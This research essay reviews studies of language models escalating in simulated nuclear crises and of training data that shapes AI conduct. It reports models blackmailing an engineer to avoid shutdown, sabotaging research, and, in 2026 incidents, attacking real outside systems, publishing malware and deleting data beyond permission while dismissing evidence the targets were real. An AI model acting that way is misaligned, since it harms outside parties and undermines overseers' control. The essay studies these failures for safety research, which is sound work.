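| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.87 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0.00% | 4.79 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.44 |
| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.10 |

No model significantly de-escalated over the 14 days in any starting scenario. All of them built up their armed forces, although they could have disarmed, which would have improved their political stability. GPT-4-Base, which had not been through safety training, once gave "We have it! Let's use it" as its justification for a nuclear attack.

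A high escalation score did not always mean violence. GPT-4 took no violent actions in the neutral scenario, where most of its 9.8 points came from posturing and, by the published counts, only about 3.9 came from non-violent escalation.

### The argument from the literature

Rivera and colleagues thought people usually behave more cautiously than language models in similar exercises. They noted that most research in international relations seems to analyse how nations escalate, and that "this focus may have introduced a bias towards escalatory actions," a hypothesis they said still needed testing.

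Their suggestion concerns what scholars choose to study. Adding secrecy gives a fuller argument about withheld writing:

1. Successful restraint leaves less text than escalation does, because governments keep it secret or because nothing dramatic happened.
2. Models trained on that text learn to treat escalation as the usual response.
3. They therefore recommend escalation more readily than competent people would.

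The claim about missing text is plausible but has not been quantified. Applying the selection formula would require knowing how often each kind of crisis is written up, and Rivera and colleagues give no figures even for the scholarly literature.

Payne (2026) points out in *AI Arms and Influence* that no crisis between great powers has ended in nuclear use, so every real example a model could learn from ended in restraint. Some of these crises are very well documented. The recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's committee during the Cuban missile crisis, for example, run to about 260,000 words. However, Payne also notes that much Cold War writing on strategy treats smaller, "tactical" nuclear weapons as usable. A model may therefore learn restraint from the history but learn from the theory that using these weapons is an option.

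Researchers also haven't settled whether models absorb such proportions, because the studies of reporting bias gave mixed results. They can more easily check the claim that models escalate more readily than competent people, by giving experts the same simulated crisis.

### Experts in the same crisis

Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) recruited 214 national security experts for *Human vs. Machine* and divided them into 48 teams. The teams advised an American president during a confrontation near Taiwan, first on when the navy could fire and then on how to respond after an AI-enabled weapon accidentally killed members of a Chinese maritime militia. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulated teams facing the same choices, in 80 games per set-up.

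GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The models were more cautious than the experts in some respects. All three were more likely to order ships to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to use the AI weapon for targeting.

Experts who began with de-escalation still took aggressive action in the second round 65% of the time, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The models were perhaps more likely to turn aggressive after a restrained start, but with so few human teams the uncertainty ranges overlap or nearly touch.

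The models' choices also depended on how the simulation was run. Asking GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to write out a discussion among the team made their choices more aggressive and closer to the experts', which implies that they were less aggressive than the experts without the discussion. With longer discussions, GPT-4o became more aggressive than the experts. These results are weak evidence of a general bias towards escalation, and the models are now old.

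### Nuclear crises between newer models

Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, both sides announced an intention and then secretly chose one of 30 actions, from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models saw descriptions of the actions but no numbers ranking them.

At least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. That figure probably overstates actual use, because it seems to include every action ranked at or above a limited strike, and two of the higher-ranked actions are threats. No model ever chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini deliberately chose it once, and the other two cases came from a rule that randomly replaced some choices with more extreme ones to represent accidents. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final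 nuclear warning in one of those cases and multiple tactical strikes in the other.

The rules gave models good reasons to escalate. The more aggressive side generally gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive its action was, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that made a concession would usually have moved closer to defeat. The wording of some scenarios also encouraged escalation. One said that whoever struck first would "likely survive and dominate" and that failing to act meant certain destruction. A cautious person might well have escalated under those instructions, but no people played the games for comparison.

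GPT-5.2 reached the tactical nuclear level in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The games with deadlines also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not be the only cause, but a fixed tendency learned from books would not explain such a large difference.

### The menu of actions

*Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on 400 scenarios written by experts, 100 of them about escalation. Varying the countries in the scenarios produced more than 66,000 questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro often recommended force when the only alternative was not using it, but mostly chose a middle option, such as threatening force, when the test included one. A test with only two options can therefore overstate a model's tendency to recommend force.

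*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), a later study by some of the same researchers, tested eight newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 151 scenarios. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could choose no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear use. Depending on the model, they chose one of the two nuclear options between 8% and 23% of the time, compared with 40% for random choice. Nearly all of the models' nuclear choices were threats, and every model chose nuclear use less than 2% of the time.

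Adding sentences about a threat to the nation's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike significantly raised the share of nuclear choices for three models, by 4 to 8 percentage points. The country being advised had a larger effect. On average, models chose a nuclear option 31% of the time when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. The difference between countries may partly reflect published doctrine, since in a smaller follow-up a quarter of the answers about China mentioned its policy of never using nuclear weapons first. This suggests that public text shapes the advice, but not that it makes models escalate too readily.

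The models almost never advised a country to acquire nuclear weapons, even though scholars write about why states build them as well as about how conflicts escalate. Models therefore do not simply recommend the dangers that scholars write about. Neither benchmark includes answers from human experts, so neither can show how much escalation would be too much.

### Chance and the referee

In the nuclear benchmark, all five runs agreed on only 43% of the escalation prompts. Such variation can inflate an escalation score. Under the 2024 scoring system, a model that picked one of the six levels at random would average 17 points per action, because the worst action adds 60 points and the best subtracts only 2.

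Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran the neutral version of the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model. Reducing the model's randomness almost to zero cut the average escalation score from 6.37 to 3.33. Much of the escalation apparently came from unlikely choices, whereas a skewed prior should show up in a model's most likely choices.

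In a separate test, the researchers left the randomness at its original setting and asked the model to think about de-escalation before it acted, which cut the average score from 6.37 to 2.76. The instruction made the desired answer obvious, but the model had evidently learned enough about de-escalation to apply it. Adding a 50-word summary of research on escalation reduced the score by only 8%. Scholars often study escalation to prevent it, and this summary warned about misread signals.

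Another possible source of escalation is the model that referees the game. *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) lists escalation introduced by the referee among five ways such exercises can fail. In the eight-nation simulations, GPT-3.5 wrote the daily summary for every model, and it was the most escalatory of the safety-trained players. A shared referee could have pushed all the players in the same direction, though it cannot easily explain why they differed.

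### Treating the exercise as a game

People take risks in a board game that they would never take in office, and a model in a simulated crisis might similarly draw on text about games. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. Presenting the decision as a game lets researchers study the models' choices, but it also removes refusals, which matter in practice.

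The evidence that a game setting causes escalation is thin. Rivera and colleagues told the models that their actions would have real consequences and never told them they were in a simulation, though the models may have inferred it from countries called Red and Purple. When Lamparth and colleagues stressed that the players were only role-playing as military decision-makers, the results for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not measurably change.

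The study of nuclear strikes varied only the language of the prompt, and some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons expresses a different attitude, which would make the result some of the better evidence that training text affects such judgements. But safety training can also work differently from one language to another, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

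### Differences between models

Models trained on similar text escalate to different degrees, which is evidence against the public literature being the main cause. In the 2025 benchmark, the smaller of two Llama 3.1 models chose force 26% more often than the larger one. In the nuclear benchmark, the Chinese models ERNIE and GLM were at opposite ends of the range. In one of Payne's scenarios, GPT-5.2 played against itself for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling, while Claude and Gemini escalated to threats against cities.

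Differences this large suggest that post-training plays a role. In the clearest comparison, GPT-4 took no nuclear actions, while about 7% of GPT-4-Base's actions were nuclear. Payne also hypothesizes that GPT-5.2 showed restraint when there was no deadline because it was trained on human ratings. Model size and undisclosed differences in pretraining data could also contribute. The comparison with GPT-4-Base is imperfect because the researchers had to leave the history of past actions out of its prompt, and a model without post-training follows instructions poorly.

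The same comparison does not rule out the original hypothesis, because pretraining may give a model a tendency to escalate that post-training then mostly hides or removes. If so, the tendency could come from thrillers and video games as easily as from political science. The commentary *Where Does AI Escalation Come From? We Don't Know* (League and Dawson, 2026), which describes a wargame between two AI-played nuclear powers, gives a fair answer in its title.

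### Testing the hypothesis

Researchers could test directly whether the scholarship on escalation makes models escalate by training otherwise identical models with and without it, then comparing them before and after post-training. They would have to replace the removed text with other writing of similar quality, and keep the scenario, the menu of actions and the referee the same. If the model trained without the scholarship escalated just as much, the scholarship would not be the cause.

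A cheaper experiment would fine-tune three copies of one model, one on declassified accounts of crises that officials defused, one on equally detailed accounts of crises that got worse, and one on unrelated diplomatic history. The models and experts would then play the same scenarios, including some in which a firm response is the better choice, because a model that always backs down has poor judgement too. No published study appears to have done this. Elbaum and Panter name fine-tuning and retrieval as next steps but tried neither.

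Even if the model clearly improved, the cause would be uncertain. Training on stories of restraint could make a model more restrained whether or not such stories were scarce in its earlier training data. Many declassified documents are also already online, so the model may have read them in pretraining. Newly declassified documents would be a better test of what models miss because of secrecy.

Lamparth and colleagues doubt that fine-tuning on classified military data would remove the differences between models and experts, because fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to choose an action but does not guarantee what it will do. This is a strong objection to relying on such a model in a real crisis, but a weaker one to the experiment, which only needs to measure whether those likelihoods move towards the experts' choices.

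## Whether text about careful conduct makes a model careful

Training a model on accounts of defused crises would help only if text changes what a model does as well as what it knows. The biology filtering experiments showed that models lack facts when the relevant text is missing, but knowledge doesn't guarantee careful conduct. For example, a security analyst can know that isolating a machine needs approval and still isolate it without asking.

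Most experiments on conduct have used text about AI systems, because developers worry that stories of dangerous AI make models more dangerous. On simple tests, a modest amount of such text greatly changed models' choices. But in several incidents disclosed in 2026, models attacked real systems even though, when researchers asked them separately, they could recognise signs that the systems were real.

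### Adding accounts of AI behaving well

An AI system is *aligned* if it acts as its developers and users intend, and misaligned if it pursues something else, for example by deceiving them to avoid a shutdown. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether pretraining text about AI affects how aligned a model is. They compared four models that differed only in that text. Each had 6.9 billion parameters, like the models in the biology study, and was trained on at least 550 billion tokens.

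Of the four models, one trained on ordinary web text and another on the same text after a filter had removed most discussion of AI. The other two trained on the ordinary text plus about 1% of extra documents, which showed AIs behaving badly in one model's training data and well in the other's. Language models wrote these documents in styles such as news articles, research papers and stories. Each document showed an AI in a difficult situation and explained why the AI had rejected the alternative course of action.

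The researchers then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with one aligned and one misaligned action. The misaligned action was always tempting, for instance because it would help an AI keep running or gain resources. The extra documents covered 2,671 of these situations.

| Text about AI in pretraining | Misaligned choices, situations the documents covered | Misaligned choices, other situations |
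|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Accounts of bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Accounts of good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI. This somewhat supports the concern about withheld writing, because it suggests that lacking good examples can matter more than having many bad ones.

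The test has an important weakness, however. A model that guessed would choose the misaligned action half the time, and the models trained on ordinary text and on accounts of bad behaviour came close to that rate. The fall to 9% may partly mean that the model had learned which answer people expect from an AI. It had not simply memorised the answers, since it did just as well on situations that the documents did not cover. But the same language model wrote the questions for both the covered and uncovered situations, and both sets drew on writing about AI safety.

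The effect survived post-training. When prompted to be a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Surprisingly, the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model that has read a lot about bad behaviour may be easier to train out of it. If so, reports full of mistakes could still be useful in pretraining, as long as later training teaches the model to avoid those mistakes.

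The timing also matters for anyone adding professional writing to an existing model. The researchers added 500 million tokens of good examples only in the last 1% of pretraining. After post-training, this model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for the model trained on about ten times as many such tokens throughout. Fan and colleagues likewise added medical text only near the end of training and found gains in medical knowledge.

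With the added documents, average scores on seven tests of general ability fell from 49% to between 45% and 47%. On PIQA's practical tasks, the model trained on good examples throughout scored 55%, down from 66%. Some of the decline may be chance, because the researchers could afford only one training run for each model. They also tested conduct with single questions, which cannot show how a model behaves hours into a job.

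### Showing the action and explaining it

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied larger models in situations where they could act. In earlier tests at Anthropic, Claude models placed in fictional companies sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid a shutdown. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that the models treated the test as the start of a dramatic story and acted as their pretraining text suggested an AI in such a story would.

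That would be a skewed prior about how AIs act, learned largely from science fiction. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Safety training had apparently shaped how the model acted as Claude more than how it expected AIs in general to act.

The researchers fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on several sets of examples and measured how often it committed blackmail, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in three scenarios that tempted it to do so.

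| Fine-tuning examples | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resists a similar temptation | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics and values | About 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such reasoning | 85 million | 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

In both 30-million-token sets, the AI always acted correctly. The sets differed mainly in how fully it explained its choices, and training on the fuller explanations reduced misaligned actions far more. If models learn professional judgement the same way, the reasons for decisions may be the most valuable part of withheld writing. They may also be the part least likely to have been written down, since playbooks usually list actions and lawyers often keep the reasons for a decision out of breach reports.

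The advice examples are especially relevant because a person faces the dilemma and the AI only comments on it. Training on them still changed how the model acted when it faced a dilemma itself. This is some evidence that a model could learn how to act from incident reports, which are also about people, although the advice came from an AI and concerned ethics rather than technical risk.

The quality of the examples mattered a great deal. To produce the advice, Claude wrote a first answer and then revised it to fit its *constitution*, a document by Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. When the researchers left out the final revision, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%, only slightly lower than without the training. Hurried notes from a real incident might therefore do little to improve a model's conduct until somebody has worked out what the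 model should learn from them.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about admirable AIs, none of which targeted the test scenarios. A large collection of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In one comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3. Many of these stories simply showed an AI handling an awkward conversation well. The benefit of the constitution documents persisted through reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards a model for desired behaviour.

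The researchers do not know what makes the stories work. They wrote many of them to show a character coping calmly with criticism or setting boundaries, but any story about a kind AI might have worked as well. They also found that the models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, so a model can evidently learn to describe a character without fully taking it on.

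### Bad advice also spreads

Training on careless professional text can also change a model's conduct. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning OpenAI's GPT-4o on wrong answers to ordinary requests for advice made it misaligned on unrelated questions. The requests covered several fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, with 6,000 generated for each, and training on wrong answers in any one field had this effect.

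Subtly wrong answers had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong ones. This matters for professional writing because an experienced reviewer would catch an absurd instruction in a procedure more easily than a plausible one that leaves out a check. But every example in these training sets was wrong, whereas real workplace documents would mix good and bad practice. The experiment shows that models can apply narrow lessons more broadly, but not how much bad advice a normal collection could contain before this happens.

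Good examples in pretraining do not seem to protect a model from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on unsafe data. Tice and colleagues tested this with their well-behaved model and found no benefit.

### How far good conduct carries over

Training on examples of good conduct can also fail to generalize. When Kutasov and colleagues trained models on scenarios resembling their test, the models misbehaved less on the test but not in a broader set of automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such scenarios, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

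Lindsey (2026), who leads work at Anthropic on understanding what happens inside models, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly. Lindsey adds that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) are more optimistic in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*. They had AI agents develop training methods for ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods outperformed those of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each.

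These findings are compatible. A model might stop deceiving people in many kinds of conversation and still behave recklessly in a situation nobody thought to test. Chen and colleagues chose problems that public benchmarks already measure, so the agents could see at once whether a method worked. Professional caution is harder to train this way, because the right moment to stop depends on the details of the job, and even a single decision was difficult to score in the studies of security and laboratory work described earlier.

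### Knowing and acting in the 2026 incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security exercises. The instructions described a fictional target and stated that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. The instructions did not state which systems the models were allowed to attack, which a professional tester would want to settle before starting.

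Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one with a similar name, copied the real company's user data and deleted records. An internal research model broke into an unrelated organisation's system but stopped after it recognised a real company's name. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon an exercise that had become impossible, but a fault prevented it, and it later attacked an outside system.

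Anthropic concluded that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and dismissed evidence that the systems were real. It found no attempt to conceal anything. In July, it had said the models seemed to believe the targets were part of a simulation, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote in their reasoning.

Ignorance is a poor explanation for much of this. Anthropic showed other copies of Mythos 5 the system responses from the incident one at a time, without the rest of the task, and the copies judged 79% of the responses to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly said the system was real at only 1% of its steps. It attributed the evidence to a simulation at 72% of steps and ignored the question at the rest. The comparison is slightly unfair because Anthropic directly asked only the other copies whether the system was real, but that cannot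 explain why the model so often reached the opposite conclusion.

Recognizing more often that the internet might be real did not make Mythos 5 more careful either. Anthropic replayed the moment when the model committed to its plan and added clearer evidence that the internet was real. The share of replays in which the model acknowledged that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. When it was told unmistakably that the target was on the public internet, it did not publish the software by its original route, though in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated alternative.

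Opus 4.7 had a different problem. When Anthropic paused the replay and asked, the model answered 89% of the time that the company was real, and 75% of the time that it had permission to attack. When asked who had given permission and whether that permission covered a real company's live system, it answered every time that the permission did not. The model could apply the rule when someone asked about it, but it raised the issue of its own permission in only 1.5% of replays.

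Reminders worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when a message restricting it to the systems named in its task came immediately before its next step, but in only 40% when it had taken three further turns since the message. It never stopped without a reminder. A safety procedure that a model reads at the start of a long job could lose its influence in the same way. The problem in SOCpilot was different, because policy text failed to improve plans that the models wrote immediately after reading it.

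Anthropic replayed the research model's run and told the model that it could end an impossible task without penalty. After its original target had disappeared, the model gave up within four turns every time. Some apparent recklessness may therefore also come from tasks that leave no acceptable way to stop.

Anthropic's evidence is limited because language models graded most of the results, the replays simulated some of the responses, and the company was investigating its own products. Anthropic gave METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and staff for a separate investigation.

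### Other sources of the same failure

The models may have known the rules but lacked examples of when to apply them. A professional tester's log might show that, six hours into a job, the tester noticed an unfamiliar company name, stopped and phoned the client to check that they had permission to continue. Such logs seldom become public because they contain clients' secrets, so a model could learn from textbooks that permission matters without ever reading how a tester realised they might not have it.

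The incidents may also have a simpler cause than missing text. Many of Anthropic's training tasks take place in simulated environments, so a model may learn to assume that any ambiguous environment is simulated. That skewed prior comes from the tasks a developer sets. In a small share of training runs, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest actions by saying, correctly, that nothing in the environment was real.

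Anthropic also left out some training that might have helped. It made two versions of Mythos 5, one of which was trained on tasks with a genuine obstacle and rewarded only for accepting failure. The company released the other version, partly because employees found it more usable. The released version's training also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions, so comparing the two versions cannot isolate the effect of the obstacle tasks.

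Anthropic now considers the omission a mistake. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1 on a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning. A version with more of this kind of training averaged about 2.8. Both started from the same partly trained model, which had averaged about 5.2. This suggests that practice at stopping can improve conduct without new documents about professional security testing.

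In 150 simulated exercises per model, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82%, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after correctly concluding that the exercise was a simulation, so they could behave differently in a real system.

### Separating ignorance from failure to act

A researcher could first ask a model, outside any task, what a tester should do on finding an unexpected system. If it cannot answer, it lacks the knowledge. If it answers well, the researcher could give it two long exercises, the first with the rules stated once at the start and the second with the rules repeated before every step. A model that stops only when the rules are repeated has learned them but does not keep applying them. Anthropic's reminder experiment suggests that this is the case for Mythos 5.

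Researchers could test whether missing professional writing contributes to a model's carelessness by training three copies of the model. The first would train on full logs of security tests, including the moments when people stopped to check. The second would train on the same logs with those moments replaced by other technical text. The third would train on the shortened logs and also practise stopping on tasks with real obstacles. If the first copy stopped at the right moments more often than the second, that would show that the missing accounts affect how careful a model is. Results from the third would show whether practice could substitute for those accounts.

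The researchers should judge these models by their actions, because a model's written reasoning can mislead, as Anthropic found. That reasoning may also become less informative. Lindsey notes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

### From stories about AI to real incident reports

The experiments by Tice, Kutasov and their colleagues used texts about AI that language models wrote and that explained the reasons for good conduct. Real incident reports are usually about people, and many are terse or leave the reasons out. The experiments did not add real reports or playbooks to pretraining and then measure how cautiously the model worked.

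Adding playbooks to the training data may teach a model procedures without making it much more careful, because a list of approved steps resembles the examples of good behaviour given without reasons, which helped Sonnet 4 only a little. Near-miss reports look more promising because they often include the reasons for good behaviour.

Researchers could test this by training models on three versions of the same real reports. The first would contain only the steps people took. The second would add their reasons, which someone might have to collect through interviews. The third would retell each case with an AI in the professional's place, to check whether a model learns more from a character that resembles it.

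The test would also need cases where the right decision is to carry on. Tice and colleagues' questions ask models to choose between an aligned action and a tempting misaligned one, so they would not reveal a model that stops too often. Anthropic faced this trade-off with Mythos 5. It left out practice at accepting failure partly because it had weak evidence that the practice made the model lazy, though it no longer thinks the practice was particularly to blame.
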